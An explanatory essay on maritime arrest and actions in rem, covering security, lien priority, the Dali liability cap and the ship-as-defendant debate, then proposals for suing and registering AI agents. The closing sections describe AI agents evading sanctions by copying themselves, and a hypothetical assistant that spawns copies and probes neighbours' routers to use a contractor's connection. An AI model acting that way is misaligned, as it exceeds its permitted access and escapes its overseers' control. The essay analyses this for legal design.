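A ship under arrest earns nothing, so most owners try to replace it with a promise of money. Under Justia's *Rule E*, the court releases the ship once someone gives acceptable security, and the two sides can agree on its amount and form. In practice, it is often a letter in which the owner's liability insurer promises to pay any judgment. If the two sides cannot agree, the judge sets a sum that covers the claim, interest and costs, up to a maximum:

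**Maximum security = the smaller of (2 × the claim) and (the ship's appraised value)**

A crew with a wage claim of $0.5 million against a ship worth $8 million could therefore obtain at most $1 million in security, twice the claim. For a collision claim of $12 million against the same ship, twice the claim is $24 million, which is more than the ship is worth, so the maximum is $8 million. The bond carries interest at 6% a year.

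When there are several claims, a court may add them together to set the bond. In some cases, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Rule 10.03 (FRCP 9) Actions in Rem and Quasi in Rem* sets the bond at double the total of the claims or the appraised value of the property, whichever is smaller. For the two claims above together, the bond would be $8 million. The owner must also pay the marshal's costs before the ship can leave.

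After the release, the security takes the ship's place. The creditor no longer has a lien on the ship for that claim and has to collect from the insurer or whoever else gave the security.

### Judgment and sale

If the creditor wins and nobody has given security, the marshal sells the ship at auction and pays the money into court. Rule E also allows a sale before judgment if the ship is deteriorating, the cost of keeping it is excessive, or there is an unreasonable delay in securing its release. The parties then argue over the proceeds.

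The buyer takes the ship free of all earlier liens, and the creditors' claims move to the proceeds. Without this rule, bidders would offer less to allow for debts they didn't know about. The rule is harsher on a supplier in another country, who may never see the notice in the local newspaper and can lose a lien without hearing of the case.

The sale is also worth less if foreign courts do not recognise it, since an old creditor could arrest the ship again in its next port. The Beijing Convention on the Judicial Sale of Ships requires member countries to recognise each other's sales. It came into force on 17 February 2026, according to LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry.

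### A ship that cannot cover its debts

Suppose a cargo ship negligently hits another vessel and is worth $8 million after the accident. Its owner owes the crew $0.5 million in wages. The other vessel's owner suffered $12 million in damage, and a bank holds a $5 million mortgage registered before the collision. The marshal sells the ship and has $8 million left after deducting custody and court costs, which take priority.

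American judges usually rank crew wages ahead of collision damage. The statute on ship mortgages puts a properly registered mortgage behind wages, salvage and collision damage, but ahead of many later claims, such as those of most suppliers to an American ship. The crew receives its $0.5 million in full. The other vessel's owner takes the remaining $7.5 million, or 62.5% of its loss, and the bank receives nothing. Without the collision, the bank would have recovered its full $5 million, and the arrested ship's owner would have kept $2.5 million.

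This ranking is hard on the bank, which can lose its whole security through one navigational error. However, the bank chose its borrower and could insist on insurance, while the owner of the other vessel could do neither.

It also gives the bank a reason to fight the collision claim, even if the shipowner has lost interest. The bank recovers some of its money if that claim falls below $7.5 million, and all of it if the claim falls to $2.5 million.

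The bank would do much better if the shipowner paid the crew and a liability insurer put up $8 million for the collision claim. The other vessel's owner would then collect from the insurer. The ship would leave free of the collision lien but still mortgaged, and its $8 million value would amply secure the bank's $5 million loan. The bank's recovery therefore depends largely on whether the owner has kept up its insurance.

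Rule C allows a creditor to sue the ship and, in the same case, anyone who is personally liable. A lawsuit against a person is an action in personam. Suppose the shipowner is personally liable for all three debts and has $6 million in other assets. After the sale, it still owes $4.5 million for the collision and $5 million to the bank. If these two creditors share the $6 million in proportion to their remaining claims, each recovers about 63% of what it is still owed.

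| Creditor | Owed ($ million) | Received from the ship alone | Received if the owner also pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Owner of the other vessel | 12.0 | 7.5 | 10.3 |
| Bank | 5.0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Total | 17.5 | 8.0 | 14.0 |

Creditors often cannot recover the amounts in the last column, because many shipping groups put each ship in a separate company that owns nothing else. If this owner were such a company, the creditors would be limited to the $8 million from the sale. Lawyers disagree about whether the ship or its owner is the true defendant in an action in rem, but in practice it matters more to these creditors whether the owner has other assets.

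### When nobody appears

If the owner in the example had no other assets, it would have little reason to defend the ship. It would have to reduce the claims by $9.5 million before it could keep any of the sale price, so it might leave the ship to the claimants.

If nobody files a statement of interest in time, the creditor asks the court for a default judgment. The creditor must still show that it gave proper notice and that the debt is real. Unlike the Privy Council in the case of the Mullick family's idol, the court does not appoint anyone to speak for the ship. The judgment can take the whole value of the ship, but it does not make an absent owner personally liable for any remaining debt.

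Other creditors partly fill the gap, since they are competing for the same money and so have a reason to expose each other's inflated claims. This works badly when there is only one creditor, or when the sums are too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

An owner who abandons a ship may also leave its crew on board. Under the Maritime Labour Convention, a shipowner abandons a seafarer by failing to pay for the journey home, withholding necessary maintenance and support, or otherwise cutting ties, including by not paying wages for at least two months. The International Transport Workers' Federation counted 6,223 abandoned seafarers on 410 ships in 2025, up from 4,726 on 312 ships in 2024. The seafarers abandoned in 2025 were owed $25.8 million, of which the federation had recovered $16.5 million. On 1 January 2026, 176 of the cases were unresolved.

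The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has slightly different figures. According to the Nautilus Federation's *IMO Legal Committee to tackle criminalisation* (2026), the agency's legal committee heard in April 2026 that there had been 409 new cases of abandonment in 2025, affecting 6,264 seafarers on 364 vessels. There were more cases than vessels, probably because some owners abandoned the same ship more than once. There were another 103 cases in the first quarter of 2026.

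In principle, arrest suits these crews well. Their wage claims rank near the top, and they can have the ship arrested without finding its owner, who may be well hidden. The ITF found that 82% of the ships abandoned in 2025 flew a flag of convenience, meaning the flag of a country other than the owner's. It estimates that only about 30% of the world's merchant ships fly one.

A bigger obstacle is that lawyers' fees and months of custody could easily cost more than the wages owed, which averaged about $63,000 per abandoned ship in 2025. Custody costs are also paid out of the sale price before wages are. If the ship is old and close to scrap value, the crew might wait a long time for very little.

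None of the cases the ITF counted in 2025 were in North America. Türkiye had the most, with 61 ships, followed by the United Arab Emirates with 54. Most maritime countries let creditors arrest ships, but the costs and delays vary. The federation's figures do not show how much of the $16.5 million came from arrests and how much from insurance or pressure on owners.

The Maritime Labour Convention requires shipowners to carry financial security for abandonment so that crews don't have to sue. In 185 of the 409 abandonment cases reported to the IMO, or 45%, the ship had no such security. Some owners fake the security. ITF's *Abandoned and unpaid* describes a Turkish-owned ship in Las Palmas with a forged wage-security certificate and a crew owed $68,000.

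A real insurer does not always solve the problem either. Four Indian seafarers aboard the Eleen Armonia, off Nigeria, had not been paid since June 2025. One of them told the ITF that the ship's insurer offered in December to help them leave, but then waited for permission from the company that had stopped paying them. The insurance was meant to protect the crew if the owner failed them, so the insurer should not have needed the owner's consent.

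In other cases, a government has to intervene, as Turkey's did before four men could leave a decrepit cargo ship off the Turkish coast, according to The Maritime Executive's *Four Indian Seafarers Rescued from Abandoned Ship After 10 Months*. The country where a ship is registered also has duties towards the crew, but some registries have removed ships from their registers while a case was still open. The IMO's legal committee considered that removing a ship does not end the country's existing responsibilities, according to LISCR.

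### The Dali and the limit on an owner's liability

Even a wealthy shipowner may not have to pay for all the damage its ship causes. The Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 caps the owner's liability for an accident at the ship's value afterwards, plus the freight it was due to earn on that voyage. The owner loses this protection if the accident happened with its "privity or knowledge", for example because its managers knew the ship was unsafe.

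Under Supplemental Rule F, the owner has six months from receiving the first written claim to ask the court to cap its liability. The owner must deposit the capped sum or give security for it. The court then stops other lawsuits over the accident and gathers the claims into one case.

Suppose the owner of the $8 million ship obtains the cap and no freight was due. The owner would owe at most $8 million for the collision, and the sale has already paid $7.5 million of that. The cap does not apply to the bank's loan, because the loan is the owner's own contract. The owner could use its other $6 million to pay the last $0.5 million for the collision and repay the bank in full, and would have $0.5 million left. The other vessel's owner would receive $8 million instead of $10.3 million, and most of the difference would go to the bank.

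An accident can also greatly reduce the ship's value. A collision that wrecks the ship may do more damage to others than one that barely scratches it, yet it leaves a smaller fund for the victims.

On 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali lost power as it left Baltimore and struck a support of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers and closing the port. The following month, the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court in Maryland to cap their liability at about $43.7 million, the estimated value of the damaged ship. A new bridge could cost $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion, the ABA Journal reported, so the cap would have covered about 1% of it.

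The companies settled with the US government for about $102 million in 2024, which covered the federal cost of reopening the port. On 12 May 2026, they finalised a $2.25 billion settlement with the state, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). That is about 51 times the cap they had sought. They have also settled all the death and injury claims.

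The companies settled with Maryland less than three weeks before trial, leaving open whether the cap would have applied. They had reason to avoid a ruling. The National Transportation Safety Board had traced the blackout to a loose signal wire in November 2025 and concluded that the disaster was preventable, and the companies would have lost the cap if a judge had found that they knew of the ship's faults. In June 2026, prosecutors revealed criminal charges against the ship's chief engineer, according to The Maritime Executive's *Criminal Charges Revealed for Chief Engineer of Containership Dali*.

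Maryland also had reason to settle. The state said it had examined the companies' resources, including their insurance limits, and had obtained as much as it could. The sum therefore reflects what they could pay as well as what the state had lost. The companies might get some of it back under the settlement's terms, according to WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026).

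Many businesses lost money because the port was closed, but most of the remaining claims failed under an older rule. In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), the US Supreme Court held that people generally cannot recover for purely economic losses when negligence damages someone else's property. On 25 August 2026, Judge James Bredar applied that rule in the Dali case and dismissed claims from dockworkers who had lost work, a shipping company whose vessels could not reach their berth, and a sugar refiner, among others. These claims would have failed even if the companies' liability had been unlimited.

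When Bredar ruled, 10 of the original 54 claims were still open, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*. The city of Baltimore can still seek compensation for a water main under the river, and Baltimore County for damage to its waterways and shoreline. Four cargo claims also remain, as Simpson (2026) reports in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*. None of the civil settlements includes an admission of wrongdoing.

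The remaining dispute is mostly about the shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, which the safety board also found at fault. Maryland intends to pursue the company. Grace Ocean and Synergy sued it in Pennsylvania, but on 3 August 2026 a federal judge held that the case should be heard elsewhere. In late October they asked the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, to revive the suit, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*.

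## Whether the defendant is the ship or its owner

In an action in rem, the creditor's lawyer names the ship as the defendant. Under the personification theory, the ship really is the defendant. It is the wrongdoer or debtor, and its owner is a separate person with something to lose. The rival procedural theory treats the owner as the real defendant and the arrest of the ship as a way to make the owner come to court.

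The two theories usually lead to the same result if the owner's crew caused the damage and the owner appears in court to defend the case. The results can differ if the owner was not at fault, or if the creditor has already sued the owner elsewhere.

Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that "a ship is the most living of inanimate things", in a passage the US Supreme Court quoted in *Continental Grain Co. v. Barge FBL-585* (1960). Holmes thought the odd rules of maritime law made sense only if judges had treated ships as though they had personalities.

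Another explanation for treating the ship as the defendant is a long rivalry between courts. Cremean (2024), in *Liability In Rem without Liability In Personam*, quotes the English judge Lord Steyn on this rivalry. The common-law courts issued writs to stop the High Court of Admiralty from hearing claims against people. The writs did not cover claims against ships, so Admiralty lawyers had a practical reason to insist that the ship was the defendant.

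### A pilot whom the law forced on the ship

On 15 July 1863 the British steamship China left New York for Liverpool with a licensed local pilot in charge. New York law required foreign ships to take one, and a master who refused still had to pay the pilot's fee. Near Sandy Hook the China hit and sank the brig Kentucky. The crew had obeyed the pilot's orders, and the collision was entirely his fault. The China's owners argued that they should not have to pay for the mistakes of a man the state had put in charge of their ship.

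In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court held a ship liable for a collision caused by its pilot, even though the law had forced the ship to take him. An employer is normally liable for what employees do because the employer chose them and gives them orders. Justice Swayne held that a ship's liability comes instead from maritime law, under which a collision immediately creates a lien on the ship at fault.

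He also gave practical reasons. Few pilots could pay for a sunken ship, so a claim against the pilot alone would often be "a mere delusion". The owners had chosen to trade with New York and had to accept its port rules. The pilot was working for their benefit, and the master could have removed him if he had been drunk or plainly incompetent.

In December 1892 the French steamship La Bretagne, also leaving New York under a compulsory pilot, hit a pier and caused more than $13,000 in damage. The pilot was again solely at fault. The pier's owner sued the shipping company and lost in the US Supreme Court in *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901). Justice Gray held that at common law a shipowner is not liable for the negligence of a pilot it was compelled to accept. The pier's owner could not sue the ship instead, because admiralty law did not then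 cover damage on land.

The Kentucky's owners could therefore recover up to the value of the China, while the pier's owner had a claim only against a pilot. The shipping companies were equally blameless, but the results differed because one pilot had hit a ship and the other a pier. Congress removed this difference in 1948 by extending admiralty law to damage that ships do on land. Claimants can also name everyone who might be liable as a defendant. California did this in a case before the Ninth Circuit (1976), separately suing the motorship Ilice, its owner, its compulsory pilot and its master.

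The personification theory explains *The China* neatly, but it does not make the result fairer to the owners, who lost their property through somebody else's mistake. Swayne's practical reasons are more convincing. An owner profits from the voyage and can insure against a bad pilot more easily than the people on the other ship can.

Those reasons do not require the ship to be a person. English judges used to excuse both the ship and its owner when a compulsory pilot was solely to blame. One of those judges, Sir Robert Phillimore, called the rule "fruitful of injustice". Parliament abolished the exemption in the Pilotage Act 1913 by making the owner liable for the pilot's fault. This gives victims a claim on the owner's other assets too, whereas the lien in *The China* reached only the ship.

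### How English judges abandoned the theory

English law was once closer to American law. In *The Bold Buccleugh* (1851), the Privy Council called a maritime lien "the foundation of the proceeding in rem", according to an extract in the CML CMI Database. Lawyers took the decision to mean that a creditor who sued a ship could recover no more than the ship was worth.

Sir Francis Jeune changed this in *The Dictator* (1892). He held that an owner who appears in order to defend the ship becomes personally liable for the whole claim, even if it exceeds the ship's value. If a ship worth $8 million causes $12 million of damage, an owner who appears risks $12 million, unless a statute caps the owner's liability. This rule makes sense if the purpose of arresting the ship is to bring the owner to court, but it would be strange if the ship were the only defendant.

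Other judges then tied the ship's liability to the owner's. In *The Castlegate* (1893), a ship's master claimed a lien on the ship for expenses he had no authority to charge to its owner. Lord Watson rejected the claim and added that no maritime lien could arise for a sum that was not the owner's personal debt. Six months later, in *The Utopia*, Jeune explained that if an owner's negligence causes a collision, the resulting lien binds whoever later buys the ship. Under these decisions, the person who owned the ship at the time of the accident had to be liable, even if someone else owned it by the time of the claim.

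The House of Lords went further in a case about a cargo of munitions. The Indian Grace was carrying them from Sweden to India in 1987 when a fire broke out in a hold. Some of the cargo went overboard, and heat allegedly damaged the rest. The Indian government and others sued the shipowner in Cochin for the missing items and won about £7,200. They also sued in England for about £2.6 million over the whole cargo in the hold, according to Casemine's *Republic of India and Others v. India Steamship Company Ltd*.

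A British statute of 1982 stops a claimant who has won a case abroad from suing again in England over the same matter if the second case is "between the same parties". The cargo owners had sued the shipowner in India and served the English claim on one of its ships. They could go on with the £2.6 million claim if the defendant in England was the ship, but not if it was the owner.

In *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, Lord Steyn held that the owner was the defendant and dismissed the claim, and the other four judges agreed. The decision dates from 16 October 1997, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd* (1997), though lawyers usually cite the 1998 law report. Lord Steyn considered the idea of suing an object a fiction that was no longer useful. He thought the procedural theory had prevailed since *The Dictator*. He also pointed out that English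 judges had refused to hear claims against foreign governments' ships because suing the ship amounted to suing the government. He relied, too, on recent decisions about European treaties on jurisdiction, in which judges had looked past the ship to its owner.

The result seems right on the facts. The cargo owners would otherwise have made the same company defend two cases about one fire. They had also served the English claim on a sister ship that never carried the munitions, so it is hard to treat that ship as the wrongdoer. But Lord Steyn did not need a general theory to reach this result, since the Court of Appeal had reached it by interpreting the statute. Singapore's Court of Appeal later declined to follow his wider remarks because they were not essential to the decision.

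### American criticism of the fiction

American judges have criticized the personification theory for well over a century without giving it up. In 1886 Justice Bradley said that holding a ship liable when its owner is not was "like talking in riddles", because the ship is the owner's property.

Cargo owners tried a similar argument in 1943, after Congress had excused shipowners from liability for certain losses. According to the judgment on FindLaw, they said that their contracts, signed "for master", were the ship's own and bound it even if the owner was not liable. The Supreme Court rejected this because an owner can only pay with property, so excusing the owner and then taking the ship would have defeated the statute.

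The best-known criticism comes from a dispute about where to hold a trial. In November 1957 a barge partly loaded with soybeans sank at Memphis, Tennessee. Its owner, Federal Barge Lines, blamed the loading and sued the Continental Grain Company in Tennessee. Continental blamed the barge's condition and sued both the barge and its owner in New Orleans for $90,000. Federal Barge Lines asked the court in New Orleans to send the case to Memphis, where it would be easier to hear the witnesses. A statute allowed a transfer only to a court where the case "might have been brought". Continental replied that nobody could have sued the barge in Memphis, because by then the barge was in New Orleans.

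In *Continental Grain*, Justice Black approved the transfer. He reasoned that the barge's owner would have to pay any judgment, whichever defendant the complaint named, and that judges had invented the fiction to make suing easier. Using it to keep a trial in an inconvenient place would defeat that purpose. Black thought earlier critics who called the fiction "archaic" and "irrational" had perhaps gone too far, because it still helped creditors who could not reach the owner. Justice Whittaker dissented, accusing the majority of ignoring that Continental had sued the barge as a debtor in its own right, not merely as a way of bringing its owner to court.

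Despite the broad tone of his opinion, Black decided only that the fiction did not control where a trial took place, and *The China* remained good law. Three years later, in *The Yaka*, the US Supreme Court let a dockworker sue a ship that his employer was running as its temporary owner, even though a statute made workers' compensation the employer's only liability to its workers. The Court based the claim on the employer's duties as a shipowner. It would not have needed to find a human or company with a duty to keep the ship safe if the ship had been a wrongdoer in its own right.

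The theory does not always help creditors either. *Note and Comment*, in the Michigan Law Review, discusses a 1920 case in which a company supplied coal to the owner of a fishing fleet, some of it for the owner's factories on shore. The supplier understood that it would have a lien on the ships, but the Supreme Court held that it had none. The note connects this result to the distinction between a ship and its owner.

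### The modern case for suing the ship

The most careful reply to Lord Steyn came from the Federal Court of Australia in *Comandate Marine Corp v Pan Australia Shipping Pty Ltd* (2006). Pan had hired a ship, the Comandate, under a contract that sent disputes to arbitration in London. After Pan had the ship arrested in Australia, its owner began an arbitration and then filed an Australian claim against another ship, the Boomerang I. Pan argued that the owner had given up its right to arbitrate by suing Pan in court. Justice Allsop rejected this for several reasons, one of which was that the owner had sued a ship rather than Pan, and Pan could become a party only by appearing in the case.

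Allsop accepted that the procedural theory explained much of English and Australian law, but he thought Lord Steyn had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. An arrest puts pressure on the owner by making it choose whether to appear and risk having to pay the whole claim, or stay away and lose the ship. The owner has that choice only if it is not yet a party. Allsop also noted that a claim can continue against a ship after someone else buys it, which is hard to explain if the defendant was always the old owner. In his view, the cases about foreign governments' ships showed only that seizing a ship affects its owner, which does not make the owner a party.

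Allsop worried mainly about creditors who sue a ship and recover too little. In the collision example from the previous section, the victim recovers $7.5 million from the sale of the ship and another $2.8 million from the owner's other assets. If suing the ship already counted as suing the owner, the victim might be unable to sue the owner again and could lose the $2.8 million. The victim could not have predicted that the sale would leave it short, because a creditor often learns how many others have claims on the ship only after winning its own case. Allsop said this would turn the action in rem into "a dangerous lottery", and that an owner might collude with other claimants to use up the proceeds of the sale.

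This is a good reason to let creditors pursue the owner for the balance, but a legislature could allow that without treating the ship as a defendant. The danger is smaller for a creditor who can find the owner at the start and sue both together, and greatest for one who can find only the ship, the situation in which Justice Black thought the fiction was still useful.

Australian courts treat the ship as the defendant, but they still generally refuse to hold it liable unless its owner is personally liable too. Cremean wants them to abandon this rule, which he traces to a remark by Lord Watson in *The Castlegate* that he considers both unnecessary and wrong. He argues that the claim against the ship is real even though its personality is a fiction, and that the law already accepts companies as artificial persons.

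Cremean is most persuasive about ships hired out to a charterer who runs them with its own crew. If that crew causes a collision, the owner may not be personally liable, and on a strict reading of the rule the victim would have no lien. English judges have sometimes allowed one anyway. Cremean overstates the problem when he suggests that the rule could leave collisions in general without a remedy, because *The Utopia* already allows a lien when the owner or its employees were negligent. Abolishing the rule would also harm an innocent owner whose ship a charterer had mishandled, though Cremean says it would do no harm. However, the owner could have required the charterer to take out insurance.

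| | Defendant before anyone appears | Can the ship be liable if its owner at the time was not? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The ship | Yes |
| England | The owner, at least under the 1982 statute | Generally not, though judges have made exceptions |
| Australia | The ship | Generally not |

Even American courts do not fully follow the personification theory. In 1901 the Supreme Court said that a ship is liable for the negligence of anyone "lawfully in possession of her". A ship that hits a pier does the same damage whether a thief or its lawful crew is steering. If it is not liable when a thief is steering, the reason must be that judges still consider who was in control and how they gained it.

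### Who speaks for the ship

In 1819 Chief Justice John Marshall said that a ship "acts and speaks by the master", meaning the officer in command. This was close to the truth when a letter to the owner could take weeks. A master who ran out of money in a foreign port could borrow against the ship to finish the voyage, much as a shebait can borrow against an idol's income when the worship is at risk. The master's authority had limits. In *The Castlegate*, a master failed in his claim to a lien for expenses that he could not charge to the owner.

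Owners can now instruct a lawyer within hours, so the owner usually appears as claimant and defends the ship, often with its liability insurer. Federal Barge Lines promised to pay any judgment against its barge if Continental did not seize it, then filed a claim to the barge and kept the right to raise defences "in behalf of the vessel". In the Indian Grace case, the owner's insurer gave security for the release of the sister ship.

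A shebait has to act for the idol's benefit, but a claimant owes the ship nothing. The claimant is protecting its own money and may abandon a reasonable defence if that is cheaper. Suppose again that a ship worth $8 million faces a $12 million claim, in a country that follows *The Dictator*. If the owner appears and loses, it must pay $12 million. If it stays away, it loses the ship. Ignoring legal costs, and assuming that the creditor cannot sue the owner elsewhere and no cap applies, the owner should appear only if

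**(1 − chance of winning) × $12 million < $8 million**

The owner therefore needs more than a one-in-three chance of winning. With a one-in-four chance, appearing would cost it $9 million on average, so it would do better to give up the ship. Nobody would then raise a defence that had a real chance of success, unless another creditor did.

A disloyal shebait can ruin an idol's worship, but a ship has no welfare for a claimant to neglect. The people who can suffer are the crew, the cargo owners and the lenders, who do not rely on the claimant to protect them and are often its opponents. An unpaid crew wants the ship sold, while the owner wants it back. The owners of the soybeans and the munitions were suing the companies that had carried their goods.

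Each group brings its own claim or asks for a share of the sale price. A bank with a mortgage can also appear to defend the ship against other people's claims. The Federal Court of Australia noted that this does not turn the case into one against the bank. This arrangement works fairly well for people who have a legally recognised claim and can afford a lawyer, but it does not help people without a valid claim, such as the dockworkers in the Dali case.

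Some ships may soon sail with nobody on board. While preparing a code for autonomous ships, a working group of the International Maritime Organization agreed in 2023 that every such ship, however automated, should have a responsible human master. The master does not have to be on board but must be able to intervene when necessary. Software that steers the ship would then be in a similar position to the pilot of the China, because a human could overrule it. Justice Swayne relied partly on the master's power to remove a bad pilot, but that master was on board with the pilot, while a master on shore may not notice the software's mistake until it is too late to correct it.

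## Proposals to sue and seize the AI itself

An autonomous ship will still have an owner and a human master, but an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, may have neither. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms somebody. The victim has nobody to sue. The same could happen if the owner were alive but hidden behind anonymous companies, or if the code came from volunteers around the world who had no control over what the agent did.

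Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest treating such an agent as admiralty law treats a ship. Ships can do enormous damage while their owners are far away, so creditors can sue the ship and have it sold. A victim could similarly sue the agent, and a court could take its money or "arrest" its software. The agent would not need to be conscious. Like Kurki, they see personhood as a bundle of separable rights and duties, and they would give an agent only those that solve a practical problem.

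Agents with no owner will probably be rarer than supporters of these proposals expect. When an owner dies, the agent's software and the money in its account would pass to heirs or, if there are none, usually to the state. The heirs may never have heard of the agent, but a court would at least have somebody to notify. An owner who hides is a harder problem, and more like the shipowners whom creditors cannot find.

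Shruti Rajagopalan identifies a similar problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She tests five liability doctrines on agents with no identifiable developer or deployer, and finds that all five fail because nobody is there to bear responsibility. But she rejects personhood as the solution because, on its own, it would give the victim a defendant to name without providing a representative for the agent, assets to collect or a way to make the agent stop. Leibo and colleagues try to use registration, capital and sanctions to provide the assets and a way to stop the agent.

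### Registration and an address for legal papers

A victim needs to know whom to sue and where to send the papers. A ship has a name on its hull and eventually docks at a port. Leibo and colleagues want AI agents to be similarly "addressable". A public authority could register each agent, or the agent could have a cryptographic identity that it proves with a secret digital key.

These proposals draw on *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), which sets out two ways to hold agents accountable. A legislature could require a human or a company to register each agent that makes contracts and to answer for everything it does. This is simple, but the law rarely makes people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and a user who tells an agent only to make a million dollars might not foresee or control how it does so. The alternative is to let victims sue the agent in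 its own name, which works only if the agent has assets that a court can seize.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares registering AI agents to registering companies. A company that does business in an American state must name someone there to accept legal papers, so a claimant doesn't have to track down its shareholders. Hadfield adds that if the law penalised anyone who dealt with an unregistered AI agent, a regulator could quickly make an agent commercially useless by revoking its registration.

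Leibo and colleagues describe two kinds of register. In the "individualist" version, a registrar checks the agent's code and the identity of any operator, and may demand a deposit that the agent forfeits if it breaks the rules. In the "relational" version, an agent can register only if another party agrees to supervise it. If the agent causes harm, its supervisor and any fellow agents that should have been monitoring it also face sanctions, though milder ones. These sanctions would give them a reason to watch the agent, but would do little for a victim if the supervisors were agents with no money.

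Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report a lighter scheme from an August 2026 workshop. A registry would link each agent to a responsible person through an identifier like a licence plate, and anyone dealing with the agent could choose how much to check. The scheme would not need new legislation. They mention a recent attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents eventually traced to OpenAI, and warn that future attacks may be harder to trace.

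Optional checks would suit honest operators, who gain customers by being traceable, but dishonest operators would look for customers who don't check. The agent that worries Leibo and colleagues may also have nobody to register it. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes encouraging registration by offering limited liability, which courts could lift as a backstop. Even then, operators might register in whichever country requires the least information, as many shipowners do.

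### A fund like the Roman peculium

A register identifies a defendant but provides no money to compensate the victim. Leibo and colleagues therefore propose a "digital peculium", in which an agent would need registered capital, held much like money in escrow, or insurance to cover the damage it might do. The idea is based on the *peculium*, the Roman slave's trading fund. The master was liable for the slave's business debts only up to the value of the fund.

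In the Roman version, creditors sued the master, who could first deduct whatever the slave owed him. A modern version would need to avoid this weakness. If an agent's fund held $500,000 and its owner claimed to have lent the agent $200,000 of it, outside creditors would share only $300,000 under the Roman rule, and the owner could leave them even less by describing more of the money as a loan. Roman law removed this advantage if the slave had been trading with the master's knowledge. A modern statute could go further and pay the owner only after all other creditors.

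Leibo and colleagues offer the peculium for the easier case, where the owner can be identified. It helps with an ownerless agent only if the money is still there after the owner dies or flees. A registrar could ensure this by taking the money as a deposit before the agent starts work and keeping control of it.

### Losing the right to operate

Courts or regulators could also cut off an agent's access to communication networks or close its bank account. The most severe sanction would be to revoke its registration. Leibo and colleagues compare this to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender and left private people to punish him. Other agents would have to refuse to deal with a digital outlaw or risk sanctions themselves. Companies that supply the underlying AI models could check a list of sanctioned agents before serving a customer.

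They also suggest that the system could encourage others to seize an outlaw's assets without liability. This seems a mistake, because the assets would go to whoever seized them first, possibly an accomplice, and the victim might get nothing. By contrast, the proceeds of a ship's sale go to its creditors in order of priority.

An agent could escape any of these sanctions by copying itself and obtaining new credentials. Some company directors similarly abandon a firm's debts and carry on the same business through a new "phoenix" company. Leibo and colleagues would keep a permanent record of which agent created which, and might put any new agent from a sanctioned operator on probation. Nothing like this exists yet. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent can now create others without any registration or record of the legal authority under which they act, and the person responsible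 may not know they exist.

### Where the comparison with ships breaks down

Alexander and colleagues object that a lawsuit against a thing lets a court decide who gets the property when the people with an interest in it are absent or unknown, but does not make the thing a legal person. American judges have sometimes called the ship itself the wrongdoer, so the history is mixed. Still, American courts have heard cases against casks of wine without treating the casks as persons, and a legislature could probably let them seize an agent's bank account on the same basis. A victim might then get all the benefits claimed for the ship argument without anyone having to decide whether the agent is a person.

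The practical differences are more serious. A ship is in one place, so a marshal who seizes it stops it from trading. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that a single conversation with an AI model can move between chips in different parts of the world. A court that seized one copy of an agent would not stop another.

An AI agent cannot run without computing power, so data centres are its nearest equivalent to the ports where ships are seized. A court could order a cloud company to suspend the agent's account, which would be easier than having a marshal board a ship. The order would fail if a copy of the agent existed on a private computer or with a provider in a country that ignored the court.

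Selling a seized AI agent to compensate its victims could also lead to more harm. A ship that has been in a collision may be as safe as any other once it has a competent new crew. But if an agent has defrauded its customers, the software is more like the navigator who caused the collision than like the ship, and a buyer could put it back to work. Deleting the software would leave nothing to sell.

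Admiralty also relies on an owner who wants the ship back and will therefore contest a bad claim. An ownerless agent has no one to do this. Unless the law let the agent hire a lawyer with its own money, a court would have to decide the case by default, and people could invent claims against the agent's fund with little fear of opposition. Rival creditors would have some reason to expose false claims, as they do when an owner abandons a ship.

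### Which AI is the defendant

Arbel and colleagues begin with a hypothetical set in 2030. A man asks his AI assistant to speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

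Such a case has at least three possible defendants. If the defendant is the model, a court would be penalising a system used by millions of people because of what one copy did. If it is the running copy, it may no longer exist by the time anyone notices the harm. Leibo and colleagues choose the long-lived agent, which they define as its past interactions, its data, its tools and the code connecting them. They assume that the developer of the underlying model will be accountable under other rules.

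Their choice is the most sensible, because an agent's history and data distinguish it from the many others that run on the same model. But history and data can be copied too. Hadfield and colleagues note that an agent can split into different versions or merge with another agent, and that an identification system would have to handle agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as those that last 20 years. If an agent commits a fraud and then splits in two, both resulting agents have its memory of the fraud. A court could hold both liable, but it would need a rule for dividing the debt.

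Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a human, who may then be liable. "Thick" identification picks out the AI that a court would have to penalise to change its behaviour. They illustrate the second with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is always blamed for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either succeeds, a court has to punish both. The right defendant therefore depends on what the twins want, and nobody can yet reliably read an AI system's goals from its code.

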